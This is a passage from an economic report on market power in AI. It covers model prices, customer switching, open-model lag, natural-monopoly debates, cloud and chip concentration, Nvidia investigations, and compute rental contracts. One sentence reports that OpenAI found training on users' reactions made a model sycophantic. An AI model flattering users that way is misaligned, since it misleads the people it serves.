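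The OECD's quality-adjusted index of model prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about a thousandth as much two years later. These declines don't rule out market power. The OECD also notes that the cost of using AI may be rising, because agents use many more tokens per task.

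The price gap between open and closed models is more informative about market power. At the same benchmark score, an open model on OpenRouter cost about 90 per cent less than a closed one. Closed models also changed price less often, in 0.9 per cent of weeks when weighted by use, compared with 10.5 per cent for open models. Many companies can host the same open model and undercut each other, but only the developer sets the price of a closed one. Although open models were cheaper, their share of tokens fell from 45 per cent in August 2025 to 25 per cent in December, when a closed coding model from xAI became popular.

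Customers may have good reasons to pay ten times as much, because benchmarks do not measure reliability, technical support, or how well a model fits the software around it. But these reasons do not rule out market power, since its most common source is a product that customers prefer for reasons rivals cannot copy. It is uncertain how much of the premium would survive a further price rise.

### Do customers switch?

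In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) examined whether models are close substitutes by tracking how usage changed when new ones came out. He collected daily usage of 249 models on OpenRouter between 11 January and 11 April 2025. For each of three releases, he plotted use of the new model against use of the rivals most likely to lose customers to it. If two models are close substitutes, use of one should fall as use of the other rises.

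The three releases had different effects:

- Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took tokens from its own predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama did not visibly change.
- Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, soon overtook every model he compared it with, yet none of them lost use at the time. It seems to have brought in new demand.
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users quickly, again without an obvious loss elsewhere. But it was free and limited how much each developer could use it, so this case is weak evidence.

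Claude's customers also stayed when a rival was cheaper and scored higher on a coding benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and, without extended reasoning, scored 60.4 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 per cent. Fradkin offers several explanations, including qualities that benchmarks do not measure, brand loyalty, and coding tools that work better with one model than another. The last is the most interesting to a competition authority because it is a switching cost.

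Fradkin states the method's limits. Other events in the same weeks, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, might have affected the results. Total use of the platform also grew about fivefold over the three months, so a rival could lose customers to the new model and still show no decline. And the study tracks tokens around a release, while market definition depends on how customers respond to a price rise.

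Fradkin's third finding was that apps multi-home. The coding tools Cline and Roo Code sent most of their tokens to Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also used Gemini 2.5 Pro heavily, and two chat apps each used a mix of models. However, an app's total combines the usage of thousands of people, each of whom might use only one model.

Demirer and colleagues, whose paper replaced Fradkin's, had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud that showed individual companies' use. The proportion of companies using more than one model rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025. Most of these companies still gave more than 90 per cent of their use to a single model, so the researchers think they were mainly experimenting. The records cover only Azure, where OpenAI's were the only widely used models in that period, so a company that bought GPT-4o from Microsoft and Claude from Amazon would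 appear to use one model.

In September 2026, 55.9 per cent of Ramp's customers paid for AI, 43.8 per cent paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. The last two figures together exceed the first by 28.5 points, so at least 28.5 per cent of customers paid both companies, or about half of those that paid for any AI. Many businesses therefore already have an account, a contract and some trained staff with a second supplier, and could move work to it faster than a business new to that supplier could. They might not do so, however, since their engineers may use Claude and their marketing department ChatGPT.

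Only Demirer and colleagues measured how customers respond to price, and only for open models, where several hosts sell the same model. When a host cut its price by 10 per cent, its tokens rose by about 11 per cent, a surprisingly weak response for identical products. At that rate, a host with a 60 per cent margin that raised its price by 5 per cent would lose about 5.5 per cent of its sales, less than the critical loss of 7.7 per cent above which the increase would be unprofitable. Each host would then be a market of its own, which is absurd when 20 others may sell the same model. The study used day-to-day price changes, and customers who ignore a change today may react to it within a year. OpenRouter's own software also picks the host for many requests. An authority should therefore distrust short-run figures that seem to prove market power.

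### How far behind are the open models?

A customer can leave a closed developer for an open-weight model only if the open model is good enough. *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, slightly further than in October 2025. On Epoch's index, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5.

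Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated a lag of about three months on 3 December, using scores from a different benchmarking company. The two methods differ, so the lag has not necessarily shrunk. It also varies by task, and in October Epoch found open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

The lag also depends on which open models a customer is willing to use. Raschka's three-month figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, while the best American open model was about six months behind. In Menlo's survey, Chinese models took 89 per cent of American businesses' spending on open models. Llama, the most popular American one, took 7 per cent, or roughly 0.3 per cent of their total spending on models. A defence contractor that cannot use Chinese models would have much weaker alternatives than a start-up that can, and an authority might reasonably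 put the two in separate markets.

### The case for a natural monopoly

Today's shares could matter less than where the market is heading. Several scholars argue that AI models are a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Economists express this through a cost function, C, which gives the cheapest way of producing any quantity. The function is subadditive at a quantity Q if, however one divides Q into two parts,

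C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q₁ + Q₂ = Q.

Suppose a developer spends $1,000 million on training a model and then $5 million on every billion queries it answers. Customers want 100 billion queries a year. One developer can answer them all for

1,000 + 5 × 100 = $1,500 million.

If two developers each train a model and answer half the queries, each spends 1,000 + 5 × 50 = $1,250 million, and together they spend $2,500 million. That is $1,000 million more than one developer would spend answering all the queries, because a second model has to be trained. The extra spending is the same however they divide the queries.

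When the two compete on price, each gains from selling a billion queries for anything above the $5 million they cost to answer, because it has already paid for training. If their models are interchangeable, they undercut each other until the price is close to $5 million and neither recovers the $1,000 million it spent on training. Eventually one gives up. The survivor can then charge a high price, and a newcomer will hesitate to train a rival model because that would restart the price war.

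The law professor Tejas Narechania made this argument in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). As Goldstein and Salib quote him, training is comparatively expensive and answering is comparatively cheap, so the average cost of a query keeps falling as queries increase. He also argues that the first application in a market gets data from real customers before any competitor does, which gives it a head start in improving quality and attracting more users. Training costs affect supply and data affect demand, but either can leave the market with one winner.

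In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) describe a supply chain in which many companies sell AI applications but a few large ones control the underlying models, clouds and chips. Companies active in several layers can favour their own products. They doubt that open models solve the problem, calling them an imperfect substitute for other competition. They also argue that rapid change in AI is no reason to delay regulation, because the industry's structure is fairly stable even though new models come out constantly, and delay gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves.

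Economists have made similar arguments. According to Akimitsu's summary, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, finds that economies of scale and scope create a structural tendency towards concentration. Economies of scope are savings from making several products together, as when one general model serves lawyers, programmers and teenagers using the same chips, data and staff. *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), written for the think tank RAND by Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk, examines the natural monopoly question. Goldstein and Salib regard Narechania and Sitaraman's economics as representative of this literature, and object mainly that it is out of date.

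### The case against

Goldstein and Salib first point out that training is expensive in absolute terms, but the relevant measure is its cost relative to demand. In the example, a second training run raises the total cost of 100 billion queries by 67 per cent. If customers want 2,000 billion queries, one developer spends $11,000 million and two spend $12,000 million, which is 9 per cent more. The cost function is still subadditive, but a second supplier now guards against a monopoly at little extra cost.

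Their rough figures for OpenAI are perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5, about $5 billion to serve its users, and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. If a rival took half of those users, the combined cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, because the rival would have to train its own model.

But these figures treat training as a single purchase, while developers now spend continually on the next model. Menlo puts annual spending on model development in 2026 at $102.5 billion and business spending on using AI at $176.8 billion. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the first covers many competing developers and the second leaves out consumers. Still, development spending has grown along with the market. If each developer responds to a larger market by spending more on its next model, growth in demand won't necessarily allow the market to support more developers.

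Goldstein and Salib also use the example of a factory that makes table tennis balls. Once it reaches capacity, another firm might build the second factory more cheaply than the first firm. The example fits AI less well, because a developer that runs out of capacity can copy its trained model onto more chips, whereas a second developer must train a model first. The better reasons to doubt a natural monopoly are that models differ and that following the leading developer costs little.

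Models differ because customers have different tastes. Some prefer Claude's manner or ChatGPT's mathematics, and some pay for both. The price war in the example assumed that the models were interchangeable. Without that assumption, two developers can each charge enough to pay for training. Fradkin's evidence that Claude's customers stayed with an expensive model supports Goldstein and Salib, but it also complicates their argument, because the market avoids a single monopoly here by leaving each developer with some market power.

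They argue that following a leading developer is cheap for two reasons. The first is that the training cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every eight months. On its own, this helps a close follower only a little, because a model that cost $1 billion to train would still cost about $595 million six months later, falling to $125 million after two years.

The second, more important reason is that a model's performance rises very slowly with the computing power used to train it. If performance grew with the tenth root of computing power, for example, doubling performance would take 1,024 times as much computing power, but a follower that used a tenth as much as the leader would reach 79 per cent of the leader's performance. Goldstein and Salib's favourite example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5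 million. GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million and was less capable. Critics reply that the $5 million leaves out the research that made the cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but note that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's method.

Goldstein and Salib respond to the argument about data by pointing to the shift to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on checkable problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct solution. Good environments for that practice then become the scarce resource, and engineers can build them without any users. More user data can even do harm. OpenAI found that training on users' reactions had made one model sycophantic, and Goldstein and Salib take this as a sign that the benefit of such data runs out. They admit that user data could matter again if models learn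 jobs like an electrician's, where someone has to try things in real houses.

Good reinforcement learning environments also cost money, and a developer with more revenue can build more of them. The shift to reinforcement learning therefore weakens the argument about users' data, but richer developers still have an advantage.

In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had more money and computers than any start-up, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Large technology companies financed both, so this is better evidence that a new developer can succeed than that it can succeed without such backing.

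### Paying for innovation with temporary power

Even if they are wrong and the leading developers do charge more than competition would allow, Goldstein and Salib think this might be good. They rely on a model by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. In the model, innovation is highest where companies face enough competition to keep trying, but not so much that they can't profit from success. Patents work on the same principle. In AI, a developer that pulls ahead can charge high prices for a few months, until followers catch up and it has to innovate again. Goldstein and Salib conclude that authorities should do nothing for now, and they particularly oppose regulating AI companies like utilities.

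They add a scenario in which companies are very large but may have little market power. In 2045 the four leading AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition keeps their profits to 1 per cent of revenue, about the margin of an American grocery chain. A revenue threshold would cover all four companies, even though a test of market power might not identify any of them.

The argument depends on the lead changing hands. If one developer wins every round, a series of temporary monopolies adds up to a lasting one. On OpenRouter, the lead did change in 2025. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of tokens at some point that year, and none of the ten most used models in December had existed in February. In 2026, however, Anthropic's share of business spending grew from an already leading position. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, argues that the strongest models attract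 the great majority of spending but that no lead is permanent. Another year of data would be a fair test of his claim that leads don't last.

### When a few months matter

Most uses of AI don't need the best model. In December 2025, 90 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models scoring about 0.6 or less on an index of benchmarks, while the best model scored above 0.7. For such uses, a lead of three or four months gives a closed developer little power, and even a year might not give it much.

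According to Menlo, open models' share of the tokens used by American businesses rose from 11 to 19 per cent in the year to September 2026, but their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent. The average open model cost $0.13 per million tokens and the average closed one about $0.70, a gap large enough to explain why 19 per cent of tokens made up only 4 per cent of spending. Businesses were sending more routine work to cheap open models, but 96 per cent of their spending still went to closed ones.

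Most of that money probably goes on programming. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used the most capable models of any group and switched quickly to new ones. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, a model that saves ten more minutes a day is worth about $17 a day, and a small price rise won't make that customer switch to a model from last summer. So an authority would be most likely to find market power in business access to top models for coding. A developer in that market may be selling only a lead of a few months, but it can do so again with every release.

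Published lags also understate a leader's advantage if the leader holds back its strongest models, because they compare open models only with closed models that the public can use. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after release, the developer was nine months ahead. The developer may also have used the unreleased model to help build its successor. The OECD lists such self-improvement among the feedback loops that could lock in a leader.

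Holding a model back may also slow followers, who can't train a smaller model to imitate its answers (distillation) without access to it. The OECD also worries about selective access, where a developer offers its best model only to chosen partners, such as large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity or finance, and leaves their rivals with worse tools. Developers may have sound safety reasons for a limited release, which an authority would have to weigh. But if no equivalent model is on sale, the excluded companies can't switch to one, so a developer could have power over them even with a small market share.

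A shortage of computing power would undermine Goldstein and Salib's case most directly. An open model's parameters are free, but someone has to run them on chips. In an informal analysis for Epoch, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. After a year at those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity would be 2.5 to 3.3 times its starting level. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, call computing power the most significant bottleneck in generative AI. In a severe shortage, the companies that host open models would have no room for customers leaving a closed developer, which could then raise its prices without losing those customers.

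A shortage of computing capacity would raise prices even without market power, so an authority would need to check whether one developer's prices rose more than the others'. Ramp found that in late 2026 the average price per million tokens fell by 21 per cent in a month, and that spending on AI grew by only 1.65 per cent in October. Some of the fall in price may come from customers moving to cheaper models, which lowers the average even if list prices stay the same. A shortage would favour developers that own chips or have reserved them years ahead, and a newcomer with an equally good model might have nowhere to run it.

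## Do cloud and chip suppliers hold market power over AI developers?

A developer that owns no chips has to rent them, often from a company that trains competing models. The power this gives the owner depends on the market, and discussions of AI competition often treat three separate markets as one.

Amazon operates in three separate markets, and its share of one is poor evidence of its power in another. It sells general cloud services, which are the storage, databases and ordinary processors on which a bank or a hospital runs its software. It also sells accelerator capacity, which is time on AI accelerators, specialised chips that do a great many calculations at once. Customers for this capacity are mostly AI developers. The third market is for the accelerators themselves, which Nvidia and a few competitors sell mainly to cloud companies. Amazon buys accelerators from Nvidia and also designs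 its own.

### General cloud services

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's share of worldwide cloud revenue fell by three points to 26 per cent and Microsoft's fell by one point to 19 per cent, while Google's rose by three points to 16 per cent, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). Oracle and Alibaba had 4 per cent each, and CoreWeave had 2 per cent. CoreWeave is one of the "neoclouds", young companies that mainly rent out accelerators. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) reports that neoclouds had 5 per cent of the market early in the year and a much larger share of its AI segments.

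Other analysts' figures differ from Synergy's. TechRadar's *Cloud spending soars as hyperscalers up AI investment* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia put the three leaders' shares at 32, 22 and 12 per cent for the last quarter of 2025. The squares of these shares add up to 1,652, which is closer to the American threshold of 1,800 than the 1,421 from Synergy's figures.

Synergy's ranking also mixes suppliers with their customers. TelecomTV explains that Anthropic is in the top ten because Synergy counts the company's platform business as a cloud service. When a business pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Google for computing power, Synergy may count the same money twice.

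American companies have a larger share of the cloud market in Europe than worldwide. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70 per cent of the European market in mid-2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers more than tripled their local revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, so their share fell from 29 to 15 per cent. The largest of them, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2 per cent each.

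The most thorough evidence on whether such shares amount to market power comes from an investigation that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ran from October 2023 to July 2025. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) defines the market as Britain and the European Economic Area together. In infrastructure services (rented processing, storage and networking), Microsoft and Amazon each had a share of 30 to 40 per cent in 2024, and Google had 5 to 10 per cent. Even at the bottom of those ranges, the three contribute 30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825 points to the HHI. In platform services (tools for building and running software), Microsoft had 20 to 30 per cent and Amazon had 10 to 20 per cent.

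The CMA found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switch provider each year. At that rate the average customer would change cloud less than once a century. Several obstacles keep them where they are:

- Providers charge egress fees for moving data out to another cloud. These weigh most on small customers and on those that store a lot of data relative to what they spend.
- Each provider's features and interfaces differ, so a customer has to rebuild software and retrain staff before moving.
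- Delays in sending data between clouds make it awkward to run one system on two of them.

Microsoft has a further advantage because many businesses need its software, such as Windows Server and the SQL Server database. Amazon and Google have to license these products to offer them on their own clouds, and for some of them they pay Microsoft more than Microsoft charges its own cloud customers. The CMA concluded that this was consistent with partial foreclosure, in which a supplier weakens its rivals without shutting them out.

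For several years, Microsoft and Amazon had also earned returns well above their cost of capital, the return that investors require. High returns normally attract newcomers, but a newcomer must first spend heavily on data centres that it can't easily resell, and its average costs stay higher than the big companies' until it has grown. The CMA decided that Microsoft and Amazon each held "significant unilateral market power". As a rough illustration, prices 5 per cent above the competitive level would add about £500 million a year to British customers' cloud bills, which came to £10.5 billion in 2024.

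Microsoft and AWS both rejected the CMA's conclusions, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*. The CMA has since accepted voluntary commitments on cloud services, as reported in Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*. The European Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below a 40 per cent market share, so a case under Article 102 might have failed on the market shares the CMA found. The CMA was using a different power, which lets it examine a whole market without having to prove that any company is dominant.

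But the finding concerns ordinary customers. The CMA decided that accelerator capacity is not a substitute for other cloud infrastructure and serves a small number of customers, primarily AI developers. It examined AI mainly to see whether AI was changing competition among general clouds, and found that it had not yet materially done so. That part of the report looks dated, because AI-specific services were about a third of the market by late 2026. Egress fees probably matter less to an AI developer than to a retailer with twenty years of records. Developers have more trouble with software tuned to one type of chip and with finding another data centre that has enough free capacity.

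### Who owns the accelerators, and who rents them out

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its holdings equalled roughly 5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip Epoch uses as its unit. Google's own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) accounted for almost 4 million of that total, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies together owned about 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad.

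Hardly any company publishes how many chips it owns, so Epoch AI estimates how many each maker sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then assigns them to owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Nvidia, for example, has disclosed that its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, and Epoch requires its company estimates to match such totals. For 2025 as a whole, it estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta 13 per cent, and Amazon and Google 9 per cent each.

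Epoch converts every chip into H100 equivalents by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, but real performance depends on the job. Its data also miss some owners. It credits all TPUs to Google, which was reasonable for 2025 but won't be for later years, because Google now sells them to other data-centre operators. An error of a few percentage points would still leave the hyperscalers with well over half.

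A share of chips owned differs from a share of capacity sold, though. Meta owned about 10 per cent of the world's computing power and kept it for itself. About half of Google's went to its cloud business, which also runs Gemini for business customers. Without Meta's 10 points and half of Google's 25, the five could have rented out at most 48.5 per cent of the world's computing power. The real figure was lower, since Amazon and Microsoft also use some of their chips themselves.

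Their share of the rental market could still have been higher than 48.5 per cent. If only 60 per cent of the world's capacity was for rent, and the five supplied 40 percentage points of that, they had two-thirds of the market. An authority would need to know how much capacity is actually for rent, and preferably how much of that is unreserved.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also estimates who uses the computing power. The figures below are in millions of H100s at the end of 2025, each with the range that Epoch thinks is 90 per cent likely to contain the true number. The sources of supply include deals made during 2026.

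| Developer | Computing power used | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, later also Amazon and Google |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google's own fleet, and some capacity that Google rents from SpaceX |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented from Google and Amazon, later also Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta's own fleet, and capacity that Meta rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
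| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own data centres |

OpenAI owned very little hardware, yet it may have had more computing power than DeepMind, whose parent, Alphabet, owns more of it than any other company. So renting has not kept OpenAI from getting large amounts of computing power. The estimated ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap widely, and the estimates for DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how Alphabet and Meta divide their chips between AI research, advertising and other work.

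The five developers together used computing power equal to about 6.1 million H100s. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of around 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation lags sales by one quarter, the equivalent of 16 million were running and the five used 38 per cent of that capacity. If the lag is two quarters, 12 million were running and they used about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five probably had less than half.

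AI developers' suppliers have enough other customers to do without any one developer. But frontier developers can also bid for the large amount of capacity they don't control, and they have been doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, their combined share will double in about two and a half years. Epoch AI suspects that these two companies caused much of the 30 per cent rise in the hourly price of accelerators in the first months of 2026. A price rise caused by growing demand doesn't prove that suppliers have market power, but it does increase the power of those with capacity left to sell.

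### The layers beneath

Akimitsu calculated an index of about 1,150 for the use of AI models and applied the same measure to the layers beneath. To make the scores easier to interpret, the last column of this table gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce each layer's score, which is 10,000 divided by the index.

| Layer | Leading share, in per cent | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
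| Cloud services | 63 (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74 (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57 (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | 86 (one firm) | at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90 (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100 (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an accelerator's processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into one working part. Lithography machines print the circuits. Akimitsu gives no Herfindahl-Hirschman index for accelerators, but the leader's 86% share puts it between 7,396 and 7,592. The lower figure is the leader's share squared, and the upper figure adds 14² = 196, which assumes a single rival made all the rest.

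A concentrated input can hurt its buyers by becoming expensive or unavailable. A price rise matters more when the input makes up a larger share of the product's cost. If gallium, a metal used in some chips, made up 0.1 per cent of an accelerator's cost, doubling its price would add only 0.1 per cent to that cost. The greater danger to chip makers is that China, which produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, might stop selling it, as it did to the United States in 2024. Accelerator prices matter much more. Servers make up 60 per cent of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, according to an Epoch estimate cited by Akimitsu, so a 10 per cent rise in server prices would raise the total cost by 6 per cent.

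Akimitsu concludes that competition policy targets the wrong layers. Merger reviews can shape the cloud and model layers, where concentration is modest, but the most concentrated layers are under foreign or state control, and only export controls and industrial policy can change them.

No order from a competition authority can create a second maker of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, though an authority could still police the terms on which ASML sells them. The argument that ASML is beyond the reach of authorities because it is foreign is much weaker. Authorities often act against foreign companies that sell in their territory, as the European Commission did against Google over Android. ASML is also foreign only from an American point of view, since it is a Dutch company within EU jurisdiction.

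The study is useful mainly because it measures concentration in every layer on one scale, which makes the rise from cloud services to lithography easy to see. It is one economist's work and relies largely on analysts' estimates for the cloud and chip layers. Akimitsu accepts that a company with a high share may be unable to raise its price if others can enter easily or its buyers are strong. Some of the figures, such as Taiwan's 92 per cent of leading-edge chip manufacturing and China's share of gallium, are for countries rather than companies. Those shares are matters for governments, and producers within one country may compete with each other.

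The study's choice of market boundaries affects its main result too. Akimitsu defines cloud services broadly, which gives a low index. This overstates the contrast between layers, because the rise starts from a lower point, though Akimitsu argues that it understates the contrast. The CMA's narrower market, for infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area, already had an index above 1,800.

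### Nvidia and the chips that compete with it

Nvidia's 86 per cent share of accelerators would easily meet the EU's presumption of dominance, and it is close to the 90 per cent that Judge Hand thought enough in *Alcoa*. As in that case, the figure depends on whether one counts what companies make for their own use. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs account for nearly 4 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power therefore can't have been much above 80 per cent, and chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei reduce it further. But Epoch AI still attributes most of that computing power to Nvidia, so its share would probably be above half on either count.

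Nvidia's software adds to its market power because programmers write code for its chips with a system called CUDA, and moving that code to another maker's chips takes work. Building a rival chip is also expensive. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) notes that only the largest technology companies active in AI had deployed custom-designed chips, because such chips cost so much to design and manufacture and each suits only a narrow use.

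Those companies are also Nvidia's biggest customers, which limits Nvidia's power over them. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium. Amazon's campus in Indiana, where Anthropic does much of its computing, held Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. That is roughly two-fifths of Epoch's median estimate of Anthropic's total computing power, so a frontier developer can do a great deal of its work without Nvidia. But this makes Anthropic depend on Amazon and Google, and Google sells a competing model. Developers can avoid both dependencies by using chips from AMD, which does not rent out cloud computing and has signed large deals with several AI developers.

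Companies that make their own chips also avoid a cost that economists call double marginalisation, which Akimitsu traces to a 1950 paper by Spengler. Suppose customers would buy 100 − P hours of accelerator time at price P, and costs are zero. A company that makes the chips and rents them out earns most by charging 50, and sells 50 hours. If a monopoly chip maker instead sells to a separate monopoly cloud, the chip maker earns most by charging 50, the cloud adds 25, and customers buy only 25 hours at 75.

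Real chips are costly to make and neither company is a pure monopolist, but integration still saves money. That saving is an argument against the proposal to separate the layers by law, because a separated Google might charge its cloud customers more. It also gives Google an advantage over developers that must pay both the chip supplier's and the cloud provider's margins.

American officials began examining Nvidia under the Biden administration. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that the Justice Department sent the company questionnaires and, in September 2024, a subpoena. Officials asked whether Nvidia made it hard to switch suppliers, and whether it gave better prices and supply to customers who used only its chips or bought its complete systems. Nvidia acknowledged favouring the customers it thought would put chips to use fastest.

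NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported that the investigation was still under way in October 2026. Officials had asked whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up. In a shortage, customers may value getting chips sooner more than a discount, so a seller can tie one product to another without changing its prices.

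Officials were also asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the platform where developers share open models. The deal could give Nvidia control of a distribution point for AI as well as the chips. Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027 and has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips.

The Groq arrangement is itself under investigation. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its chief executive and chief operating officer but did not buy the company, so the deal did not trigger the automatic review that a merger would have. The Justice Department has formally demanded information and could impose a fine, but would probably not undo the deal, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. In November 2026, hours after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen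 Huang resigned as chief executive, the news site Semafor also reported an antitrust investigation of the company, without details of its scope, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. Such investigations often take years and may end without a lawsuit.

Authorities elsewhere have examined Nvidia too, with inquiries in the EU, Britain, France, South Korea and China by Kirkwood's count. The French authority raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. In June 2024 it published a market study that raised concerns about pricing, limits on production and unfair contract terms, but such a study is not a finding that anyone broke the law. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the country's anti-monopoly law. Kirkwood described these inquiries as largely stalled in December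 2025, and thinks that governments eager to build their own AI data centres now have a reason to go easy on the company that supplies them.

### Renting from a rival

Google rents computers to Anthropic, owns shares in it, sells its models and competes with it, and Amazon's position is similar. Microsoft likewise owns a large stake in OpenAI and rents it computers. It also sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, on machines that OpenAI does not control. Epoch guesses that counting these machines would add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's total computing power. Nvidia has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which spend much of their funding on renting chips, many of them Nvidia's. A developer may hesitate to switch to AMD when Nvidia is one of its investors, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

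SpaceXAI is an unusual case because it is a competitor that became a supplier. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone was about half of the computing power SpaceXAI had been using at the end of 2025. A company trying to shut out a rival would be unlikely to do this. The price is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025, which suggests that a rival will sell if the offer is high enough. Epoch thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

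Renting from several suppliers should weaken each one's hold over a developer, but only if the others have spare capacity. Suppose a developer needs 100 units of capacity and rents 50 from one company, 30 from another and 20 from a third, while everyone else in the market has 10 units free. If the smallest supplier withdrew, the developer could replace only half of what it lost. It would therefore have to pay that supplier nearly any price, even though the supplier provides just a fifth of its capacity. If 60 units were free elsewhere, the developer could replace any one of the three. A supplier's power over a developer therefore depends more on spare capacity than on market share, and spare capacity was scarce in 2026.

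Rapid growth strengthens AI developers' bargaining position because suppliers have to compete to provide the additional capacity. A developer that quadruples its computing power in a year adds three-quarters of its new total in that year. This may be why OpenAI, which began with Microsoft, was able to add Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon as suppliers.

Long contracts also guarantee access, so Google can't simply cut Anthropic off or raise an agreed price because Gemini is losing customers. But the minimum payments make it costly to leave. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon come to about $27 billion a year if spread evenly until 2033 and 2036. Even without any payment to Microsoft or SpaceXAI, that is slightly more than Anthropic's whole computing bill in the second quarter of 2026, which was reportedly on course to be about $6 billion, or $24 billion a year. The commitments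 will soon be a small part of its spending if that spending keeps doubling, but Anthropic will owe the money even if demand for Claude falls.

The CMA concluded that a milder form of these contracts, in which cloud customers commit to spending a certain amount, does not harm competition because other providers can profitably bid for those customers. That holds only if rivals have capacity to sell. During a shortage of accelerators, a contract for capacity through 2033 also takes that capacity away from everyone else. Google Cloud's backlog of signed orders grew from $157.7 billion to $240 billion in the last three months of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic can sign contracts of this size, which give them some protection. A developer starting out in 2027 would have to wait behind them or pay a neocloud's asking price.

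## When does control of an essential input bring a provider within reach?

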